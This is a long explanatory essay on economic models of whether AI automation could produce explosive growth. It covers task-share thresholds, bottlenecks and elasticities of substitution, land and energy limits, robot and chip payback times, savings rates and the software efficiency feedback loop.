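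The estimates of diminishing returns come from Bloom and colleagues and from a study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, that share needs to reach only 13% for growth to become explosive. Automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate.

The threshold seems surprisingly low next to the earlier examples, in which machines did everything. A rough calculation, simpler than the one in the paper, makes it easier to understand. Let f be the share of tasks that AI does in every sector, and suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1%:

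1. Research effort rises by f percent in every field. With a return of 5, chips improve by 5f percent.
2. With a return of about 1, AI software improves by f percent.
3. Output rises by about 1.5f percent, if labour earns 60% of income. This includes the extra work AI does in production, better technology in general, and reinvestment in ordinary machines. The economy can afford that many more chips.

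Better chips, better software and more chips together increase the number of AI workers by about 7.5f percent. If f is 13%, the first 1% increase leads to roughly another 1%, and the loop sustains itself. Below that threshold, each round of increases is smaller than the last, but the rounds still add up, so growth rises steeply as f approaches 13%.

Two thirds of the total comes from chips. In the paper's calibration, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods (five times as much in the rough calculation). The result therefore depends heavily on Moore's law continuing, with returns to hardware research as high as they have been so far. If the return in hardware were 1 instead of 5, the rough threshold would be 28%.

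The paper also simulates a less even case, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In that simulation, output reaches infinity within six years. In the rough calculation, software contributes about 1, which is right at the threshold. This is consistent with Forethought's even odds for software alone. The other sectors add about 0.3.

Both the 13% and the six years rest on the assumption that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and find that with them, explosive growth requires AI to keep taking over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode. In that case, passing 13% would be hard to notice in the growth figures and wouldn't by itself justify a forecast of explosive growth soon.

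### When does the clock start?

Roodman's median explosion date of 2047 is based on the assumption that the size of the economy still drives growth as it did in the past. If the demographic explanation is right, this stopped being true in the leading countries well over a century ago, and will become true again only when AI can do a large share of people's work. Each decade AI takes to reach that point delays the acceleration by a decade, however much the economy grows in the meantime. On this view, explosive growth by 2047 would mean that AI had arrived in time, and would not confirm the historical curve. Trammell and Korinek cite a median forecast of 2033 for human-level AI on the prediction platform Metaculus. That is fairly close to Roodman's date, but he used no information about AI, so even a revision of decades to the forecast wouldn't change his estimate.

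Automation will probably come eventually even without a breakthrough. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a machine that can do any job already exists but costs too much. Its price never falls, but wages rise until the machine is cheaper than a human worker. If it is ten times too expensive today and wages grow 2% a year, this takes about 116 years. For the acceleration to start this century, the cost of AI workers has to fall, and ten thousand years of output data don't help predict whether it will, because that depends on engineering.

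Once AI has restored the feedback loop, the historical curve is more useful because the same kind of feedback drives growth, but its steepness may still be wrong. If full automation initially raised growth to 6% a year, the timing formula would give 24 years to reach 30% with Roodman's B, but 68 years with the B of 0.2 that follows from Bloom's estimate for the whole economy. If the lower B is right, the historical curve would place explosive growth more than forty years too early, even if applied only after full automation. But if AI workers cost as little as Erdil and Besiroglu suppose, growth would reach 30% almost as soon as automation was complete, without the long acceleration that the curve implies.

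A forecast therefore needs two probabilities: that AI will be able to replace workers widely, and that such AI would cause explosive growth. In 2021, Davidson put the first at more than 30% by 2100 and the second at more than a third, which together gave explosive growth a chance of more than 10% this century. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about 50%. Davidson's first estimate now looks too low, because he relied partly on surveys and reports in which human-level AI was likely to be decades away. His second depends on how economies respond to automation on a scale nobody has yet observed.

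## What could keep growth slower than the models predict?

The 13% threshold in the previous section applies only if the tasks left to people never hold growth back. Most arguments for slower growth start from the opposite case, in which AI does most of the work but something essential stays slow.

### One task a thousand times faster

Suppose a company takes six months to design each medicine and six months to test it. If AI makes design a thousand times faster, design takes about four hours, but testing still takes six months, so the company goes from one medicine a year to just under two. Making design a million times faster would add almost nothing more.

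The company might do better if extra design work could replace some of the testing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the elasticity is 1 or more, output can grow without limit even when only one task improves, but if it is below 1, the slow task limits how far output can grow. The medicine company has an elasticity of 0.5, and the table shows what happens at other values if each task starts with half of total costs.

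| Elasticity between the tasks | Output after one task speeds up a thousandfold | Ceiling, however fast that task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times as high | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 6.0 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones model an economy made up of such tasks. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest, and the elasticity between tasks is below 1. As machines accumulate, whatever they make becomes cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. In the medicine example, design falls from half of the product's value to 0.1%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The sectors that improve fastest shrink as a share of the economy, so overall growth depends increasingly on the slow ones.

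Automation counteracts this by giving machines more tasks. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and the two forces balance. Growth settles at a steady rate and labour still earns about two thirds of income, even though machines eventually do almost everything. Growth explodes in this model only if machines do every task. Aghion and colleagues show that automating half of the tasks in production and research can be enough if the elasticity is exactly 1.

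### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American data, with an elasticity of 0.3. They call the remaining slow tasks weak links. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had performed in each year, a step they call heroic. By this estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did in 1950 but had not taken on new ones, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. With other elasticities, the loss ranges from 57% to more than 100%, but in every case better machines helped mainly because they spread to new tasks.

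They then simulated two futures from 2020, one in which the historical pattern continues and one in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Historical pattern | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
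| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite |

(In a newer version of the fast case, growth reaches 13% by 2040.)

The fast case gives a rough measure of how much a simple hyperbola overstates the speed. Its feedback corresponds to a B of about 1.06, so at 4.2% growth the timing formula 1/(B·g) gives about 23 years to reach infinity, whereas the simulation takes almost 40. Jones and Tonetti warn that the formula only approximates their model, but they attribute the delay to weak links.

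In the slow case, if people's share of the tasks falls towards zero, growth keeps rising towards 19% a year, but takes far more than a century to get there. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. These two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth data alone which one we were in.

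Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, and attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to the 2030 date. Both replies give reasons to think the weak links will disappear sooner, but neither shows that they don't matter while they last. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of those links. Jones says this can take a long time and gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading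 more than twenty years after the American defence agency DARPA held its 2005 contest for driverless vehicles.

### How high could a surge go?

Even a permanent bottleneck allows a large one-time gain. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* describes an exchange in which Davidson conceded to Benjamin Jones that bottlenecks will eventually slow growth but still argued that a period of explosive growth could come first.

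Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the size of the gain. Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of some tasks, and all the people and machines it frees move to the share f that it can't do. Then

output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. The freed workers matter a great deal. Jones and Tonetti estimate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, with unlimited productivity. Their formula gives a gain of only about 19%, but it leaves everyone else's work unchanged. If the displaced people and equipment all moved into the remaining tasks, the gain would be 79%. A real economy would probably land in between, since not every accountant can become an electrician.

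The next table uses an elasticity of one third, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, and spreads each gain evenly over different periods.

| Share of tasks AI can't do | Total rise in output | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8-fold | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| 25% | 8-fold | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | 32-fold | 41% | 19% | 9% |
| 5% | 89-fold | 57% | 25% | 12% |

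The height of the surge therefore depends on the elasticity, how much work is left to people, and above all how quickly AI takes over the rest. By the same formula, growth of 30% a year requires people's share of tasks to halve about every four years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it has halved about every forty years since 1950.

A real surge would probably be uneven. Suppose AI takes over 2% of all the original tasks each year. This adds about 3 percentage points to growth at first, 6 when half the tasks are left, and 30 when a tenth are left, because each of the last tasks removes a larger part of the remaining bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore doubt that slow automation would prevent explosive growth, and consider a transition of 30 to 40 years about the slowest plausible. But if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the simulation by Aghion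 and colleagues, growth never speeds up in this way, although the two patterns look similar early on.

The formula optimistically assumes unlimited output from AI. If AI only multiplied the effort on each task by ten, output would rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The elasticity is also disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between labour and capital in the United States. These may be too high for the formula, which needs the elasticity between tasks, because they can include companies switching tasks from people to machines.

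### Land, energy and waiting

Even if AI could do every human task, physical inputs could still limit growth. Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use. Buildings and other urban land cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million habitable square kilometres. If land and energy use rose in proportion to output, an economy growing 30% a year would fill the habitable land in about 16 years and use all the sunlight in about 26. Nobody would build on every farm and forest, so the practical land limit is lower unless land use becomes more efficient. These limits would end an explosion rather than prevent it. Even at 3% growth, the economy would reach the energy limit in about 230 years.

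Apart from any ceiling on energy, growth could be limited by how quickly people can build power stations. The best precedent for rapid construction is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest. Erdil and Besiroglu note that explosive growth is only twice that peak, and that AI could help with the building. They also find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly, provided that the world's stock of machines and buildings can grow 30% a year. China's example is encouraging but not closely comparable, because China could buy machines and designs from richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do.

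Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. The previous section's calculation for a fully automated economy assumed that natural resources earn only 5% of income. That share could rise if resources are hard to replace, because they would become more valuable as everything else became abundant, as testing did in the medicine example. With a return to research of 0.32, growth would stop accelerating once resources earned about a third of income.

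Some research also involves waiting. Engineers can test a change to software quickly, but a trial of a drug to prevent dementia has to last long enough for some participants to develop it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not stop an explosion in AI research if automation is fast enough, but no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes could slow it. Laboratories can run many experiments at once and use simulations to skip the least promising ones, which amounts to raising the elasticity between thinking and testing. In the first table, a thousandfold speed-up doubles output when this elasticity is 0.5, and still raises it only sixfold when the elasticity is 0.75.

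Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate how often new bottlenecks appear. Growth has become roughly 30 times as fast since the farming era, and one major bottleneck, population, appeared in that time. A standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a 40% probability that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true probability is much lower, because growth can accelerate even if some inputs are fixed. A single past case is weak evidence about how likely another bottleneck is.

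### Regulation and human checks

Governments could restrict the training of AI, the data it learns from or the jobs it may do. To prevent explosive growth altogether, such rules would have to last for decades in nearly every large economy, which Erdil and Besiroglu think is unlikely. They cite England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Because the military and economic rewards of AI are so large, Erdil and Besiroglu expect control of it to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of the weapons without stopping it.

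A weakness of the English example is that the bans were meant to keep the machines from foreigners, while English factories went on using them. A government that wants to keep AI out of its own hospitals and courts has an easier task. Such rules can also slow the economy without covering all of it. A commenter on Understanding AI's article imagines a house that costs $5,000 to design with AI and $25,000 to print, on a $750,000 city plot where the law forbids apartments. Making design and construction free would lower the total price by about 4%.

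People may also have to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise consider it quite plausible that unreliable AI would prevent explosive growth if a quarter of tasks still needed people and the elasticity were about one third. Elsewhere in the same review, they use the same two numbers to argue that growth could be explosive even if customers insisted on human service. Both conclusions are possible because the numbers imply an eightfold gain in output, which is explosive if it arrives within about eight years but may not be if it takes twenty.

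### Paying for a person

If customers want human teachers, carers and baristas, no improvement in AI can automate those jobs. People still pay to watch humans play chess, for example, even though computers play better than any human. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5% to 10% of today's tasks are like this, and that people would fairly readily accept other goods instead, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7. Under those assumptions, output could still rise several thousandfold or more.

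This calculation holds the share of such tasks fixed, but the share may grow. AEI's *The end of work not yet maybe not ever* notes that richer societies tend to want more services from people, such as live music and personal training. Coffee machines already work well, yet a barista in Washington earns about $17 an hour because customers can afford to have a person pour the coffee. If people spent most of a much larger income on one another's time, measured growth would slow even while factory output grew quickly, because human time is limited.

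Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI systems might eventually own property and buy things themselves, and that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if GWP did not. The second point is a significant concession, because it means a GWP forecast could be wrong even if the economy changed as fast as the models predict.

### Nine objections at once

Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth. They consider regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and flawed output statistics unlikely to prevent it. They rate research becoming harder than expected, the preference for human work, the laws of physics and the precedent of earlier technologies as very unlikely to do so.

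The argument from earlier technologies is stronger than its rating suggests. Electricity, engines and computers transformed the economy without speeding up the steady growth of American income per person. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that AI, unlike those inventions, could replace workers in general. That is a good reason to treat AI differently if it can do nearly all work, but the comparison with earlier technologies is closer if it can do only most work.

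Several unlikely objections can also add up. If each of the nine had an independent 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would succeed. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chances are linked, which lowers the combined risk. If large numbers of AI workers turn out to be very good at solving problems, they will find ways around many bottlenecks at once. If not, several objections may succeed together. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 50% if AI can do most or all human tasks, though they consider anything below 20% unreasonable. Their overall forecast is much more cautious than any of the nine ratings.

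### Hammond's critique

Samuel Hammond argues in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that the models predict explosive growth almost by assumption. Once AI replaces labour in these models, output depends only on inputs that output can buy.

One objection is that adding workers runs into diminishing returns. Qatar has an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers, and Hammond says each additional one adds very little value there. He therefore expects the return to research, which Erdil and Besiroglu set at 0.32, to fall towards zero. But a country that adds workers without adding equipment is a poor comparison for an economy that adds both. In Erdil and Besiroglu's other calculation, output grows 30% a year with no new technology, so a zero return to research would stop the acceleration, but growth might still be fast.

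His point about aggregation is harder to answer. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but eventually people want hamburgers too, and not all ideas about pizza help with hamburgers. If a larger economy spreads its research over more products, it may not improve each one any faster. Growth theories built on this idea remove the link between size and growth that the hyperbola depends on, but they still allow a surge from putting far more workers and machines into production.

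Hammond also cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon suggesting that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount occasionally increases after inventions such as electricity. Suppose productivity now rises 2% a year, and AI makes the yearly amount ten times as large. Growth jumps to 20%, but after ten years productivity has tripled, so the same yearly amount adds less than 7%. Hammond expects something like this, a possibly dramatic acceleration followed by steadier growth, and struggles to imagine 30% growth lasting. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if it exceeds 30% in even one year, so the two sides disagree less about a short surge than about a long one.

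### Does predicting infinity refute the model?

Output can't be infinite, so a model that predicts infinite output must fail at some point. A model of steady growth must fail eventually too, since growth of 3% a year for a thousand years would multiply output about seven trillion times. Both models may still describe an economy well while it is far from its limits.

How fast the economy will be growing when it meets those limits depends on B and on how much room is left. If the economy can become N times its present size before a limit stops the acceleration, then

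growth at the limit = growth today × N^B

Starting from 3% growth, this gives:

| Room to grow (N) | B = 0.2 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5% | 11% | 30% |
| 67-fold (all habitable land) | 7% | 30% | about 200% |
| 1,000-fold (all sunlight) | 12% | 134% | about 3,000% |

With Roodman's B of 0.55, the economy would fill the habitable land just as growth became explosive. With the previous section's B of 0.2, growth would not become explosive even by the time the economy used all the sunlight. A gentle acceleration is therefore much more exposed to physical limits than a steep one, because the economy has to become enormous before it grows quickly. (If automation raised growth abruptly at the start, the economy could reach a high growth rate with much less expansion.)

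The room to grow isn't fixed, either. The economist Anton Korinek told Understanding AI that much of the growth from very advanced AI would come from new and better goods rather than more of the existing ones, and such goods need not take more land or energy. Planes, in Erdil's example, may never fly much faster but could become far more comfortable, though even comfort may have a limit. Nobody has a good estimate of how far such improvements could go, and peak growth depends heavily on this. With Roodman's value of B, growth peaks at 11% if the room to grow is tenfold and at 134% if it is thousandfold.

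## When could growth be faster than the models predict?

An economy can also grow faster when it is far below its limits. For most of history, the human population stayed near the Malthusian ceiling, the largest population that current technology and resources can support at subsistence, so it could grow only as fast as the ceiling rose. A hyperbola fitted to that history mostly reflects the ceiling's rise. It is little help in predicting how fast a population grows when it is far below its ceiling, which is where AI workers might start.

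### Why population grew so slowly

In Kremer's figures, world population rose from 5 million in 5000 BC to 425 million in 1500. That is an 85-fold increase, but it took 6,500 years, so growth averaged only 0.07% a year. Populations can grow much faster. The population of the United States, which had plenty of land, grew 2.9% a year in the 1820s. At 3% a year, an 85-fold increase would take 150 years.

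Kremer's farming model, introduced in the first section, shows what held growth back. Output is

Y = A·L^β·T^(1−β)

where A is technology, L is the number of workers, T is the fixed amount of land and β is labour's share of output. With T set to 1, population settles where income per head, A/L^(1−β), equals the subsistence level, c:

L = (A/c)^(1/(1−β))

This is the ceiling. If c stays the same, then

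growth of population = g_A/(1−β)

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. With β at 2/3, technology that improves by 0.1% a year lets population grow by 0.3% a year, about the rate around 1700. The speed at which people can reproduce doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Kremer notes that technology keeps speeding up in the model, while people's ability to reproduce does not. This limit starts to matter once the population that technology can support grows faster than people can multiply. If population can grow by at most 3% a year, it falls behind once technology improves by more than 1% a year. Income per person then climbs well above subsistence, and growing wealth eventually leads people to have fewer children.

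### A sudden jump in the ceiling

Suppose technology abruptly becomes four times as good. With β at 2/3, the ceiling rises 64-fold (4³). Output quadruples at once, then rises another 16-fold as the population grows. The table shows how long that takes. The hyperbola starts from growth of 0.3% a year and uses Roodman's B of 0.55.

| What sets the pace | Time for population to grow 64-fold |
|---|---|
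| Hyperbola fitted to earlier growth | about 545 years |
| People multiplying by 3% a year | about 140 years |
| Workers whose number doubles every year | 6 years |

The hyperbola is so far off because the population behind it was nearly always close to the maximum that technology could support. Kremer's fuller model, in which population takes time to adjust, allows for a surge. If income starts high for the size of the population, population grows quickly relative to technology until the excess income is gone.

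The surge ends when the gap closes, but by then output is 64 times as high. With B at 0.55, the fitted curve implies that an economy that much larger grows almost ten times as fast, so growth of 3% a year before the surge would become about 30%. A temporary surge can therefore bring forward the whole later acceleration, provided size still speeds up growth.

There is no clean historical example of such a surge for the whole world. The spread of farming is the most obvious candidate, and Garfinkel's radiocarbon graphs do show steep regional rises that then level off. According to Kremer, the atlas that supplies most of the early population figures also seems to assume that population rises after a major invention and then levels off until the next one. But world growth stayed below 0.1% a year until about 1000 BC, presumably because farming took thousands of years to spread and the global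 ceiling rose gradually. The Black Death also left room for regrowth, yet world population grew only 0.2% a year in the fifteenth century, so room to grow doesn't guarantee fast growth.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel suggests that growth in each era may have been too messy to fit any simple curve, but may have had a rough upper limit. Wandering hunters, for instance, were limited because they couldn't accumulate draught animals and other farm capital. He finds this the most likely alternative to a hyperbola. If he is right, we can infer little from one era's growth rates about what is possible in the next.

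### How many AI workers would pay their way?

An AI worker's equivalent of subsistence is its running cost, mainly chips and electricity. A company gains from adding copies only until another copy would earn no more than it costs to run, so the number of AI workers has a ceiling too.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the job of a knowledge worker, earning $20 or $200 an hour. Each additional worker earns less as the workforce grows, because buildings, land and other inputs don't grow with it. By the farming formula, if workers initially earn R times their running cost, the workforce can grow by a factor of R^(1/(1−β)) before an additional worker earns only its running cost.

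| Earnings per hour, at a cost of $2 | Room to grow if AI does only cognitive work (β = 1/3) | Room to grow if AI does all work (β = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| $200 | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

These factors apply to people and AI workers combined. AI workers would start as a small part of that total, so their own number could grow by a much larger factor.

If AI could also build all the other inputs, energy would probably limit growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion human-sized robots, about 12,000 for every person alive, if they used energy as efficiently as the human body. Today's machines need much more energy for comparable work, so the same sunlight would power fewer of them. Going from 8 billion people to 100 trillion robots would take about 320 years at 3% growth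 a year, but only 14 years if the number doubled every year.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman makes an argument close to the ceiling argument. He expects growth in an automated economy to depend on how quickly machines can copy all of their own parts rather than on the number of people. He also explains why the growing number of chips has had so little effect on output so far. A leading AI chip can do roughly as much computation as a human brain, but adding 10 million of them to a world with 8 billion brains raises the total by only about 0.1%.

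The effect would also become visible late, as with the small automated sector in Christiano's earlier example. If 10 million AI workers doubled in number every year, they would take almost ten years to match 8 billion people.

### When there is no gap to fill

The argument fails if AI workers are at their ceiling when they arrive. This could happen if AI learns one task at a time and companies adopt it for each task as soon as doing so is profitable. Each new use would then start close to break-even, with little room for a surge.

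Automating a narrow skill can also leave the economy largely unchanged. Shulman's example is arithmetic, which used to be a job for people called computers. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but the value they create isn't billions of times those people's wages, because the rest of the economy had limited use for more of it. Shulman says that doubling computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects that to rise to a full doubling or more if AI can replace people broadly. Until then, the bottleneck tasks discussed in the previous section limit the economic gains.

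Even without a gap at the start, the ceiling for AI workers could rise much faster than the ceiling for farmers did. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years, which has the same effect as a steady fall in the subsistence level. With β at 1/3, the ceiling would rise about 50% a year, and once AI workers made up most of the workforce, output would grow about 15% a year. This assumes that prices keep falling even as demand grows rapidly.

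Demand could instead push prices up. Software can copy itself in seconds, but every copy needs a chip to run on. If manufacturers can't make more chips, or utilities can't power them, customers will bid up the price of computing until a copy costs as much as it earns. The gap then closes through higher costs instead of more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their estimates leave out this effect. High prices would give manufacturers a strong reason to expand, though, so a shortage that new factories can fix would delay the surge rather than prevent it.

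In the farming age, gross world product could double because the population doubled, without anyone becoming better off. If official statistics don't count what AI workers use as consumption, most of the extra output from AI eventually has to benefit the existing human population. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection and think it would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI couldn't speed up research. But they note that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. Building chips and robots also counts as output, so measured growth could be very fast while living standards were still catching up.

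### Machines that build machines

Christiano describes two routes to hyperbolic growth, and his case for them doesn't depend on ancient data. One is physical expansion, in which machines build more machines while spare energy lasts, and the larger economy also improves its technology. The other is technology that is so easy to improve that it can accelerate without physical expansion, as computer hardware and software might. He thinks further dramatic acceleration is a good bet if AI makes either possible.

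The speed of physical expansion depends on how quickly machines pay for themselves. With wear and tear included, the earlier formula for a fully automated economy becomes

growth = s·A − δ

where s is the share of output that goes into new machines, A is now what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and δ is the fraction of the machines that wears out each year. The payback time is 1/A.

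Forethought estimates the payback time from the output of American manufacturers, which produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of physical capital they used. At that rate, capital takes about two years to produce its own worth. This ignores construction delays and the human labour that current factories need. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four. Forethought therefore estimates a payback time of about a year or less.

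The other calculation uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, with the skill of a very productive worker, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and pay for itself in five months. But the robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will make robots for years. Doubling the number of robots in five months would also require doubling the number of factories, and a new factory currently takes one or two years to build. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one because AI could replace the human planners and engineers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

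Most of the note suggests that robots would at first double in about a year, but its appendix concludes that a few years is likely. This matters because 30% annual growth requires doubling every 2.6 years, and if robots took three years to double, their number would grow by only 26% a year.

A short payback time also isn't enough for fast growth if people consume most of what the machines produce. The next table assumes that a tenth of the machines wear out each year.

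| Payback time | Growth if 20% of output is reinvested | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 38% | 110% | 182% |
| 1 year | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 years | 0% | 15% | 30% |

While robots are a small part of the economy, their owners can put nearly all of them to work making more robots. That becomes harder as robots produce more of what people consume, so even if the robot population doubles every year early on, the economy may not later grow that fast. But existing industry could give robots a head start. 80,000 Hours suggests that the factories that now make about 90 million cars a year could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots.

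Chips might pay for themselves even sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a leading AI chip cost about $30,000 in 2023, plus $10,000 a year for electricity. A chip that earned $20 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about nine weeks, but at $2 an hour it would take four years. The payback time therefore lengthens as the number of AI workers approaches its ceiling.

Robot production would also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. In the industries that Forethought reviewed, costs typically halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. For robots, it expects between one and five doublings before their growth rate doubles, which corresponds to a B between 0.2 and 1. Roodman's 0.55 is within that range, so robots wouldn't necessarily raise B, but would mainly start the acceleration at a higher growth rate. With a B of one third, the formula 1/(B·g) gives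 100 years to the explosion for an economy growing 3% a year, 13 years if robots double every three years, and about four if they double every year.

Forethought uses animals to estimate how short doubling times could become. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. In its middle calculation, robots double every few hours by the time they reach the limit set by sunlight. This assumes that the same learning curve holds while the number of robots grows a billionfold, and that no other equipment they need improves more slowly. The comparison with animals is also loose, because making robots, unlike breeding flies, requires chip factories. The estimates for the first few doublings are much more useful, since they start from existing prices and factories.

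### Investing a larger share of output

Roodman's model assumes that people invest a constant share of output, but they might invest a larger share if they could buy very profitable machines. In his model, doubling the share doubles the growth rate for an economy of any given size. With B at 0.55, an economy growing 3% a year takes about 55 years to reach 30% growth. If extra investment doubles its initial growth rate to 6%, it takes 24 years.

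More investment would also allow rapid growth with more expensive AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 30% growth without technological progress assumes a saving rate of 20% and a cost of about $15,000 per AI worker. At a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, the same growth is possible at a cost of up to about $41,000. A high estimate of the brain's computing power would raise the cost to $150,000, too much for 30% growth at any plausible saving rate. A tenfold fall in hardware prices would make up the difference, which would take about eight years if prices halve every two and a half years. The later capable AI software arrives, the further the initial cost of an AI worker is likely to be below the maximum that allows 30% growth.

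Erdil and Besiroglu note that high returns would encourage saving, and that wealth might concentrate among people who save a lot. But people who expect to be much richer soon also have a reason to spend now, so it isn't certain that people would save more.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, considers what would happen if the share kept rising for centuries. Investors in his model want to be paid for waiting, and they want more if they expect to be richer in the future anyway. With his standard assumptions, this leads to

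growth of output = (p − n)·x/(1 − x)

where p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, and n is population growth. The savings share, x, includes an adjustment for benefits of investment that go to people other than the investor. As x approaches 1, growth shoots up. The last two rows apply the formula with population growth at its 1995 rate.

| | Adjusted savings share (x) | Growth of output |
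|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 1825 | 34% | 1.3% |
| 1905 | 50% | 2.2% |
| 1995 | 68% | 3.4% |
| If the share reached 90% | 90% | 14% |
| If the share reached 95% | 95% | 30% |

Hanson extended the trend and estimated that the share might approach 100% around 2150. But he used the model itself to calculate the historical shares from the growth rates, so their rise is not independent evidence of what caused the acceleration. If we include spending that replaces worn-out capital, the estimated share rises only from 49% to 56% over the same two and a half centuries.

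Hanson's condition for a faster switch is more useful than the date. A new technology would have to greatly improve even the worst investment that people still make, because otherwise competition for the few best projects uses up the gains. In 1998, he found it hard to see how any single technology could do this. AI might if it could do nearly any job, since almost every project needs workers, but not if it excelled at only a few tasks.

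### Software that improves itself

Christiano's other route could advance much faster than the wider economy. Once AI can do AI research, the number of automated researchers depends on the number of chips and how efficiently the software uses them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens gains in efficiency to population growth among these researchers. Gains in capability act separately, by letting AI do more kinds of research.

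To see how the efficiency loop works, let E be the efficiency of the software and hold the number of chips fixed. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to E. Putting this into Jones's equation for new ideas gives

growth of E = constant × E^(λ+φ−1)

This is a hyperbola if λ + φ is above 1, which is the same condition as a return to research above 1. If λ is 1 and the return is 1.2, B is only one sixth, well below Roodman's estimate for the world economy. But according to 80,000 Hours, software efficiency has been more than tripling every year. At that rate, the formula 1/(B·g) gives about five and a half years to the explosion, whereas an economy growing 3% a year with the same B would take 200 years. The software loop can be fast even if it accelerates gently, because it starts from a high growth rate.

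In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought published a model of this loop. According to 80,000 Hours, the loop begins once AI can do the work of top researchers with little human direction. The outcome then depends on how much progress additional research produces when the number of chips stays fixed, and on how soon other constraints stop the loop. Davidson estimated that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly as much as ten.

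With efficiency tripling in each normal year, three years' worth of progress would let the same chips run 27 times as many AI workers, so 10 million would become 270 million. Ten years' worth would multiply the number by about 59,000. These workers would also be more capable than the original ones. Even so, the central estimate is that the pace of software progress temporarily triples, which is much less extreme than hyperbolic growth toward infinity.

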